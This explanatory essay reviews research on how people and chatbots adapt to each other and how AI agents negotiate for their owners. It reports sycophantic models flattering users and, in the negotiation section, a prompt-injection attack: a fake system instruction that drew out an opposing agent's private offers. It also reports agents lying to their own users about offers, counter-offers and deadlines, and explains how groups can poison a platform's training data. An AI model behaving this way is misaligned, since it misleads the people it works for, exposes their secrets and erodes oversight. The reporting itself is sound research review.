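Chatbots also adapt to people outside negotiations. A language model writes each reply by predicting what should follow the conversation so far, so the user's words help determine the model's. People also adjust their language to whoever they are talking to, mostly without noticing, which linguists call accommodation. The model usually adjusts more within a single conversation, but people may adjust more over months or years.

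### Within a single conversation

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured both sides in real conversations with ChatGPT, including 5,000 in English. For each feature of language, the score is

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the partner's last message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

For example, if someone uses a negative such as "not" in 30% of all replies, but in 45% of replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.15. A score of zero means the partner's usage makes no difference.

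Blevins scored function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, which people choose with little thought. Blevins also scored the 100 most common nouns that have at least one synonym, so that the speaker could have used a different word.

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to a user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| A user, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
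| People in technical support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted to its users about twice as much as they adapted to it on function words, and about three times as much on nouns. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. The main exception was negatives, where users scored 0.081 and people talking to people scored close to zero. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users in the seven other languages that Blevins studied.

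The noun score probably overstates how much the model imitates, because an answer to a question about a file will naturally mention the file, and a long answer has more room to repeat the question's nouns than a short follow-up has to repeat the answer's. But the difference between asking and answering can't fully explain the model's score, because askers and helpers scored nearly the same in the support chats between people.

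The conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that larger models adapted less than smaller ones, and that models trained to follow instructions adapted less than those without that training. So more capable models do not necessarily accommodate their users more.

Accommodation is also a poor guide to which side has more power when one side is a model. Between people, the one with lower status usually adapts more. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* reports that language models given high-status and low-status roles by researchers adapted almost equally.

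*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) reports a partly different result from 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o. The study compared the function words in each message with those in the partner's previous message, and with those in a random message from another conversation. The difference between the two similarities measures how much each side adapted to that partner. It averaged 0.068 for the model and 0.037 for users, so the model again adapted more.

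But the model adapted at the start. Its gap was 0.171 in its first reply and then stayed near 0.068, while the users' gap grew by about 0.004 with each message. If that growth were linear, the users' gap would rise from about 0.02 to 0.05 over ten messages.

The growth in similarity came only from pronouns, as users' rates of "I" and "you" moved closer to the model's. It was small, and similarity rose in only about half of the conversations. People also say "I" less as telephone calls go on, so some users may have drifted towards the model's style without responding to it.

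Blevins found no consistent trend over the course of a conversation. Blevins points out that both results can be true, because someone who responds to each message at a constant rate can still become steadily more like their partner.

People and language models can converge in meaning while diverging in style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* covers 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. Meaning converged in about 77% of them, style diverged in about 57%, and the AI led the accommodation. Working out a shared shorthand is different from repeating a partner's words. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people can form such conventions with other people, and models with other models, but people and models can't form them with each other.

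### Words that people keep

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people keep using a chatbot's words after the conversation ends. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary.

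The synonym each person encountered was random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. A human partner might have had a similar effect, since studies of people talking to each other found effects about as large. Participants also had to remember the word for only three minutes.

Yakura and colleagues transcribed 824,634 episodes of unscripted podcasts, published between 2017 and April 2026, to look for lasting change. They searched for words that ChatGPT favoured when it edited human writing, such as "delve". They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

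Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and 8 less common (2 clearly). Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, had already found such words increasing in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often prepare those talks in writing, possibly with a chatbot's help.

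Use of "delve" later fell. In the most recent months, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. By then, the press and social media had made the word known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Hearing it less from chatbots could explain a return to normal, but the fall below normal suggests that people were avoiding it. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed above their estimates.

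People kept using words that ChatGPT rarely uses. They seem to have added some of the words it uses often to their speech without moving towards its vocabulary as a whole.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

The Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment adapted to a model as they used it. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. The model could also adapt to the writers by making Indian suggestions, but only after the writer had included Indian context in the text.

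Agarwal and colleagues found that a language model's suggestions made Indian and American essays more similar, raising their similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where identical texts score 1. To see which group's writing had changed, they compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Indian writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, nearly twice the 0.12 by which American writing moved closer to unassisted Indian writing. Both groups' writing changed because both were using the same model.

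Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess a writer's nationality. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unassisted essays to 83.5% on assisted ones. For emails asking a boss for leave, where writers had no reason to mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

However, 53% of the text in the Indians' assisted essays came directly from the suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans. The experiment therefore measured what people and the model wrote together, not whether the Indian writers would have written differently the next day without the model.

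Other controlled experiments have found that AI help makes texts more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other.

Evidence that whole websites have become more uniform since ChatGPT is weaker. Researchers usually turn each text into a list of numbers and calculate how close the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed that this closeness can mostly reflect the texts' length. An earlier analysis by Liu found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed much less.

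Liu and Shu cut the same comments to different lengths and found that the comments' similarity rose by eight times the reported effect between 10 words and 150. When they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The difference disappeared once they controlled for length. Length also explained an apparent rise in similarity on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

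Agarwal and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem because participants' essays were of similar length in all four groups, and the researchers compared people writing at the same time instead of following a website over several years.

### When the model is wrong

Copying a model's mistakes is more clearly harmful than copying its style. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad. They trained a neural network on the answers, then showed its judgements to new people doing the same task.

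| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| The first 50 people | 53% |
| The network trained on their answers | 65% |
| New people, first 50 trials with the network | 51% |
| The same people, last 50 trials | 61% |

The new participants gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so they weren't just copying it each time. When other people took the network's place, the final group's answers didn't become significantly more biased.

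The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers were completely random except that 53% of them were "sad", the best prediction would be "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, and it did predict "sad" every time. When they added the same small bias to otherwise correct answers, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

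In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that was always correct improved their own estimates, reducing the average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. One that guessed about 25 points too high pushed their estimates up by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were about equal relative to how much people normally vary.

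Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

These experiments tested how bias passes from people to a model and from a model to people. They didn't test a repeated cycle, because nobody trained a second network on the new participants' answers. Training one might have increased the bias again, but a developer could also notice and correct it.

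### Fast adaptation, slow defaults

The model does most of the adapting within a conversation, but people seem to pick up lasting habits from it. This may be because the model's adaptation ends with the conversation. Its defaults, or how it behaves before it knows anything about the user, change only when the developer updates the model, and then for everyone at once. Like the slow side in the Red King models, the defaults may stay in place while people move towards them.

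As an invented example, suppose a chatbot begins each conversation by moving 60% of the way from its default style to the roaster's. She closes a tenth of the remaining distance, which is 4% of the original gap, and keeps a quarter of that change afterwards. The chatbot does 94% of the movement in each conversation, but it returns to its default for the next one, while she starts 1% closer. After 100 conversations, she has moved 63% of the way to the default, which hasn't changed. Any two users who had done the same would also be 63% closer to each other.

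In this example, the chatbot's adaptation helps preserve her style. If it never adapted, she would close a tenth of the whole remaining gap between their styles in each conversation, and 2.5% of that gap would stay closed afterward. After 100 conversations, she would have covered 92% of the original distance.

The explanation requires people to keep some of what they pick up, and the picture-guessing game supports this, at least for a few minutes. People don't have to be unusually open to influence from machines, and Blevins found that they adapt to ChatGPT about as much as to other people. But a person's friends and colleagues may influence their language in many different ways, while one model influences all its users in the same way.

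Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network in which one speaker always used a certain word. The word spread much further when that speaker was connected to many people than when the speaker was placed at random in the network, and it reached people who had no direct contact with the speaker.

The history of "delve" fits less well with the idea that people simply follow the model's defaults. If they did, use of the word should have returned to its old level when newer models dropped it. OpenAI's change also shows that the public can influence the defaults. A single user has little influence on them, even one who trains an AI on purpose.

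A language model's influence on its users' style should weaken as people divide their time among models with different defaults. A chatbot that kept notes on each user could also carry its adaptation to that user into the next conversation, and would then have less effect on the user's style.

### How little researchers have measured

Few studies come close to a direct test, which would follow the same people through many conversations and measure how both sides changed. In their review, Moghaddam and Alipour counted 12 works in which only people adapted and 8 in which only the AI did.

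These counts don't show that people do more of the adapting. The human group includes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which less experienced users gained most from AI help, and the AI group includes algorithms that learn which cases to pass to a human expert. Neither kind of work compares how much each side changed. The works coded as mutual adaptation include a theoretical account of how people and AI might evolve together and the SIL robot, which leaves more of the adapting to the person after a failure.

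The coding is also hard to check. Moghaddam and Alipour name only 15 of the 27 works in which either side adapted, and they don't report how often they agreed before resolving disagreements. They chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so the counts can't show how common each direction of adaptation is in everyday life.

One cited work found that repeated AI advice can erode the knowledge that people have and the AI lacks, which suggests lasting harm.

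### When adaptation becomes flattery

A model can also harm users by adapting to them too much. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues that found sycophancy common in leading models. Flattering answers could make people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair the relationship. They also increased people's trust in the model, preference for it and dependence on it.

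Suppose the roaster quarrels with her delivery driver and asks a chatbot who was at fault. It has only her account and takes her side. She likes the answer, doesn't apologise and loses the driver, so she ends up worse off even though only the chatbot adapted.

In the exoskeleton example, the machine could learn from how the wearer moved, because the wearer's comfort was the goal. A user's approval of an answer is a poorer guide to what is good for them, since people like to hear that they are right. If a developer trains a model to win approval, the training may reward flattery. Users can't easily correct this, because the harm often comes later and they may never connect it with the chatbot.

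Flattery also limits how far people's opinions will converge on a model's defaults, because a model that tends to agree with its users can confirm a different opinion for each of them. The roaster and her driver could consult the same chatbot, pick up the same phrases and each become more certain that the other was to blame.

The effects may be more serious for people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing the spiral* discusses how a model mirrors the user's language as a possible mechanism in delusions associated with AI. People build understanding and rapport by reusing each other's words, so a user might take a model's mirroring as a sign that it shares a belief when it has only repeated the words.

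If a model gains people's trust by flattering them, its mistakes could also influence them more. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people who saw another person's answer changed their own in 11% of disagreements. They did so in 32% when the researchers told them that such answers came from an AI.

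## Negotiations in which one side has the stronger AI agent

People can also have an AI agent, called a delegate, negotiate for them. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use delegates for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). If the coffee roaster used one too, two agents would negotiate her prices, and the result might depend on whose agent was better.

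### An office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such negotiations with real belongings. In December 2025, the company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents listed items, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting the employees.

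Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods.

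The table compares how people did with Opus and with Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

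The median price was $12 and the mean was $20, so each price effect was about an eighth of the mean. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two kinds of pairs also traded different items. Even the estimates for the same item may include more than haggling skill because, as Anthropic notes, Opus agents may have found better trading partners. That would still benefit their owners, but as an advantage in search, like the chain's ability to get hundreds of quotes.

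The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice. The sums were small, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. A company that negotiates for profit might use a better model more aggressively.

### Haggling over a price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. As a baseline, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators they tested, on both sides, then replaced it on one side with a weaker model.

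Buyers with the weaker agent paid 1–2% more than the baseline, and sellers with the weaker agent received 7–14% less. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit is larger. A dealer who pays $80 for something and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the price but 70% of the profit.

These results do not show that buyers have little need for a good agent. In the baseline, the buyer got only about 6% off the retail price, so accepting the full retail price would have cost the buyer only 6–7% more, while a seller could have accepted a much lower price. The comparison also covers only the 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal.

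Some weak agents made worse mistakes than haggling badly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded its owner's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Other agents revealed the budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this. Sellers then quoted prices close to the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. An agent that revealed the roaster's minimum price could leave her worse off than if she had bargained herself.

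### Contracts that lose money

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied contracts between a supplier and a shop. They ran 9,840 negotiations using a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The supplier makes goods for $30 each, and the shop can resell them for $60. Only the shop knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

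A buyer can easily misjudge such a contract. Suppose the buyer resells units at $60 each, demand is about 40 units, and the seller offers 60 units for $2,600. The buyer will probably sell only 40 of them, for $2,400, and lose $200. A buyer who assumes all 60 will sell would expect $3,600 in revenue and think the contract is profitable.

Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money. When the same model played both sides, flagship models never accepted such a contract, mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and baseline models did so in 19.2%. Nearly all these failures came from the two models that don't reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini (with a failure rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Google's baseline model, which does reason this way, had a rate of 2.9%. The two worst models were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate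 the effect of reasoning from that of age. In 79% of the bad contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than the goods would probably bring in.

Before an agent signs a deal, ordinary software can calculate the profit for the agent's side. A seller's profit is the payment minus the cost of the goods, and a buyer's is the expected revenue minus the payment. If the profit is negative, the software blocks the deal. Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for weaker models.

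The check is reliable only if its cost and demand figures are accurate. It also prevents losses but doesn't improve a poor split, since a contract that earns the roaster one dollar and the chain a thousand would pass.

### Who gets the larger share

Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with its mid-tier model, GPT-5-mini, to see how a capability gap affects the split of the surplus. The table shows the buyer's share, and the seller gets the rest.

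| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model gets more as either buyer or seller, whichever model it faces. In the unequal pairs, talks lasted 2.46 rounds when GPT-5.2 was selling and 2.03 when it was buying, so part of its advantage seems to come from holding out.

Models of the same rank from different developers divided the surplus very unevenly. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller against the other two flagships. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's developer is a better guide than its capability rank to which side gets more. But they paired only flagships across developers, never a weak Google model against a strong Alibaba one, so they haven't shown that the choice of developer can outweigh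 a large capability gap.

The negotiators' patience had an even larger effect. As in Rubinstein's model, each side had a discount factor, and the instructions gave both agents both numbers. Liang and Xu could explain only 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion, or about 14% of the total variation, and capability accounted for 8% of the explained portion. These figures come from games in which the same model played both sides, so they don't measure the effect of a capability gap.

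In the unequal pairs, which allow a fairer comparison, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was much more patient to 67% when the buyer was much more patient. Swapping the models' roles changed that share by 17 percentage points, so patience mattered more than twice as much as this particular gap between models.

An agent's owner can choose how patiently it acts, regardless of the actual cost of delay. Liang and Xu assumed that each round of delay reduced the value of the seller's payoff by 30%. Seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when their instructions put the reduction at 10%. The roaster could tell her agent to act as if she were in no hurry, which would be an easy way to make the kind of commitment that Schelling described. But the chain could give its agent the same instruction, and it might not believe that the roaster was in no hurry. The agents in the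 experiment had no such doubt to resolve, because they received each other's discount factors as facts.

When delay reduced a deal's value only slightly, five of the nine AI models did better as buyers if their instructions overstated the loss, although Rubinstein's model would suggest that a more patient buyer does better. The agents also tended towards equal shares. Where theory predicted a share of about 13% for an impatient buyer, buyers got 40%. This tendency protects a party in a weak position, but a developer could remove it through training.

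### Knowing what the other side wants

Knowing the other side's minimum price can greatly help a party that makes the final offer. In a longer negotiation, an agent also has to know how to use what it learns. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by having two copies of the same model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

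The scores below are averages for completed deals. A score of 0 means a side did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The seller's score fell by an amount small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. The agents understood the information, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

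Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to ask for in exchange for each concession. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient.

These results don't mean that better prediction is worthless, since the list gave only priorities and not the lowest acceptable price.

Models of different strength also fail for different reasons. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models, and its results suggest that smaller ones negotiate poorly even when they know their opponent's type. It found that stronger models have more trouble deciding what to do while they are still unsure of that type. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 a running estimate of its opponent's type closed only 1% of its gap to an all-knowing benchmark. Models also misused social cues, for example by conceding too much to a friendly opponent.

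Some models do not adjust to their own bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People typically settled on $230,000. When given details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini typically settled on $225,000 in all six versions of the game, whether the seller had good alternatives and plenty of time or neither. Shah and colleagues also report that better models did not negotiate better, but the evidence is weak because they tested only four small models.

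More recent models still leave much of the possible gain unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on deals with several terms. The models nearly always reached an agreement but often missed trades that would have helped both sides. A model that learned to find those trades could use them to benefit both parties or to take more from a weaker agent, so today's payoff gaps may be a poor guide to later ones.

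### Instructing and supervising an agent

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

Instructions mattered more in the competition that MIT Sloan describes. Entrants from over 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played more than 180,000 negotiations against each other. Warm agents did consistently better than cold ones. One agent told to use "ruthless tactics" did badly because other agents kept walking away. The winner prepared for each negotiation by ranking the issues and deciding when to walk away. The results may differ from Anthropic's because these entrants designed a whole strategy, while Anthropic's employees mostly specified a negotiating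 style.

Another successful entrant used prompt injection, which hides instructions to a model inside an ordinary message. Its agent sent what looked like a system instruction, which asked the opponent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promised that the answer would stay private. An agent that follows such an instruction reveals its owner's secrets, even if it is good at bargaining.

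Owners can also stay involved in the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked alone with agents that could consult a user and needed the user's consent to a deal. The same model negotiated for both sides, and GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. Across eight models and seven games, the side with a user earned 13.7% more. A user who gave advice only at the start raised earnings by 7.0%, and one who just sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" didn't raise them.

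The gain was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the 1.7% gain for the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 was not significant. Some of Haiku's gain may have come from having a stronger model to advise it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% with another copy of itself as the user. A real user may give worse advice than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Pan and colleagues did not pair unequal agents. Still, the roaster might make up for some of a weak agent's disadvantage by talking to it before it negotiates, though this would take some of the time that delegation was supposed to save her.

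### Facing an AI without one

One side may have no agent at all. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka played ten games in which two players divided 100 points. A third of them played against each other and the rest against GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counter-offer, and the first could then refuse that and make a final offer. Each stage of delay reduced a payoff's value by 40% for the first player and 60% for the second.

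If both players cared only about points, the first would offer the second 16. In the final stage, the first player could take all 100, which would be worth 60 to them one stage earlier. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 at that earlier stage and keep 40, which is worth 16 to them at the start.

Almost nobody offered that little. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of 260 games. People moving first earned 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against each other. Those moving second earned 36.7 against GPT-5.4 and 38.0 against each other. Since people played both roles equally often, they did a little better overall against GPT-5.4 than against each other.

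GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier games, so only the people could learn across the ten games. They made lower offers over time, and by the later games they accepted nearly all of GPT-5.4's offers below 50. They were right to accept 40, because even getting all 100 points in the next stage would have been worth only 40 to them. Refusing might have been better against an opponent that could remember the refusal and offer more in the next game.

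People accepted offers below 50 even more often when the AI's earnings might go to another participant (97.6%, up from 86.0%). A company might therefore get people to accept worse terms by presenting its agent as working for a particular person. However, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may find an AI's offers less appropriate even when it acts for someone.

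### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Someone who has access to a capable model must decide how much to let it do. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three trading games in groups of three. They exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Players could ask a model for advice before acting in one game, have it comment on a move they had planned in another, and let it make the move for them in the third.

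The table compares how much of the largest possible total gain each group achieved. The last column shows which kind of help people said they would choose in another game.

| Help available | Share of possible gain | People who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

Groups did best with delegates, but this result is uncertain. The p-value for the difference from groups without help is 0.033 before correcting for three comparisons and 0.10 after. The groups without help also came from an earlier experiment, so groups were not randomly assigned to receive help or go without it.

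People preferred the adviser because it left them in control. They changed about 30% of the offers it recommended and kept about 70% of their own offers after hearing from the coach. Delegates proposed larger and more lopsided trades than people usually do. Many of these trades helped both sides, and people who edited or ignored the model's suggestions seem to have missed some of them.

People who never let a delegate make an offer received about half of the delegates' advantage. They each got 21.8% of the possible gain, compared with 20.1% for those who used the delegate and 17.9% for players in groups without help. Neither improvement over the players without help was significant after correction. People chose whether to use the delegate, so the non-users may have been better players to begin with, but the experiment gives no sign that facing a delegate hurt them.

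*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a chip-trading game to compare people with GPT-4o and with a purpose-built program that estimated what chips were worth to the other players. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and GPT-4o 62%. The purpose-built program achieved 74–80% across the versions, although it proposed trades that favoured itself so heavily that opponents often refused them. Each kind of player faced only its own kind, so the experiment does not show how much the program would have taken from people.

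### Whether the loser can tell

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reads the early evidence as showing "predictable losses for the ill-equipped agent". That fits Project Deal and the two OpenAI models, where unequal models from one developer competed over a price or a surplus. The losses are harder to predict when the models come from different developers, or when the stronger one can't apply its knowledge. In the chip game, a better agent's proposals could raise everyone's payoff. The roaster's dealings involve both shared gains and competition, because a good agent on the other side might find a delivery schedule that saves both of them money and then haggle over her share of the saving.

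A person with the weaker agent might not notice a loss. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. But if one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other meant unfair to the buyer, ratings of deals that were bad for Haiku sellers and deals that were bad for Haiku buyers would cancel out in the average.

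The participants' rankings avoid that problem. They ranked the results of all four markets after seeing what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result. That is consistent with chance, and a significant difference would have required at least 20. People may have noticed a slight difference, but the experiment was too small to tell.

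Prices varied so much that even a careful participant would have had trouble noticing the difference between the models. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The reported p-value implies that the difference for a single item was typically about $9 away from that average, so Haiku would have got the better price for roughly one item in three. Someone would need to see about 50 items sold by both models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

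Most people will see only one result for each deal. A hotel chain that buys from hundreds of roasters could use a different model to negotiate with half of them and compare the prices. A roaster that negotiates once a month would need years to learn much that way.

The roaster's own agent may also mislead her. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents treated their own users improperly in 14.3% of games, for example by misreporting the other side's offer, claiming to have made a counter-offer they never sent, or inventing a deadline. This misconduct wasn't associated with better or worse results, so a user could not have detected it from the payoff. The roaster would notice a contract that lost money when she did her accounts, but not that a contract earning her 75 a day could have earned 90 with a better agent.

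## Coalitions, competition and enforceable promises

A roaster who can't tell how much she is losing because of her agent has little chance of fixing the problem alone. But there are other roasters and other buyers, and a third party enforces the laws that bind both her and the chain. Any of these facts can change the terms available to her, however well or badly she bargains.

### Steering what a platform learns

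The chain's agent forecasts the roaster's replies from records of thousands of deals. The roaster can't change those forecasts by behaving differently, because her deals are a tiny part of the records. A group of roasters might be able to. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models such a group as a fraction α of a platform's users who agree on how to change their own data before the platform trains on it.

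The group picks a signal, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and a label that it wants the platform's model to attach to the signal, such as "software developer". Members add the signal to their data and, if they can, change the label too. The group's success, S, is the chance that the trained model gives the target label to a randomly chosen person who adds the signal. If the platform learns perfectly from its data, then

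S ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α

where ξ is the share of other people's data that already contains the signal. Δ, which is at most 1, is the largest lead that any other label has over the target label in that data.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 résumés. The group wrote 1,000 of them, and 99 of the other 99,000 happen to contain its symbol. Those 99 can outweigh at most 99 of the group's 1,000, so the group succeeds at least 90% of the time. If 990 of the others contained the symbol, the guaranteed success rate would drop to 1%. A very small group can therefore succeed with a rare symbol, because it competes only with people who already use that symbol.

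No platform learns perfectly, so *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound in which Δ becomes ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε). Here ε measures how far the training data would have to shift for the platform's model to be the best possible one. With ε at 0.05, the guarantee in the example drops from 90% to 89%.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that tagged each résumé with up to ten computing skills. The group's members inserted a rare dash every 20 words. When they could also change the labels, they controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1–5% of the whole set. Even then, they could get the target skill onto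 the model's list but not reliably to the top.

Training the model for longer made it easier to steer. A platform that learns more faithfully from its data also learns more faithfully from the group, so the group's influence comes partly from the platform's skill at learning. The platform may lose little from this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding one song to a sample of playlists made a commercial-scale model recommend the song more, while other users' recommendations stayed largely the same.

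### When the platform fights back

The platform in this model trains on whatever it receives. A real platform could find and delete strange symbols, and a signal rare enough to work well is also easy to spot. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users often have no control over whether a platform trains on their data. It proposes that they pool their queries to build a rough copy of the model, then use the copy to find changes that will sway the model already in use.

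Protecting people's privacy can make it harder for them to act as a group. Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single person's data can affect it much, usually by limiting the influence of each record and adding random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found on four datasets that stronger privacy meant a group needed more members to succeed. They warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for resisting its users, though they found no specific evidence of this. Noise strong enough to stop a large group would also make the company's own model less accurate.

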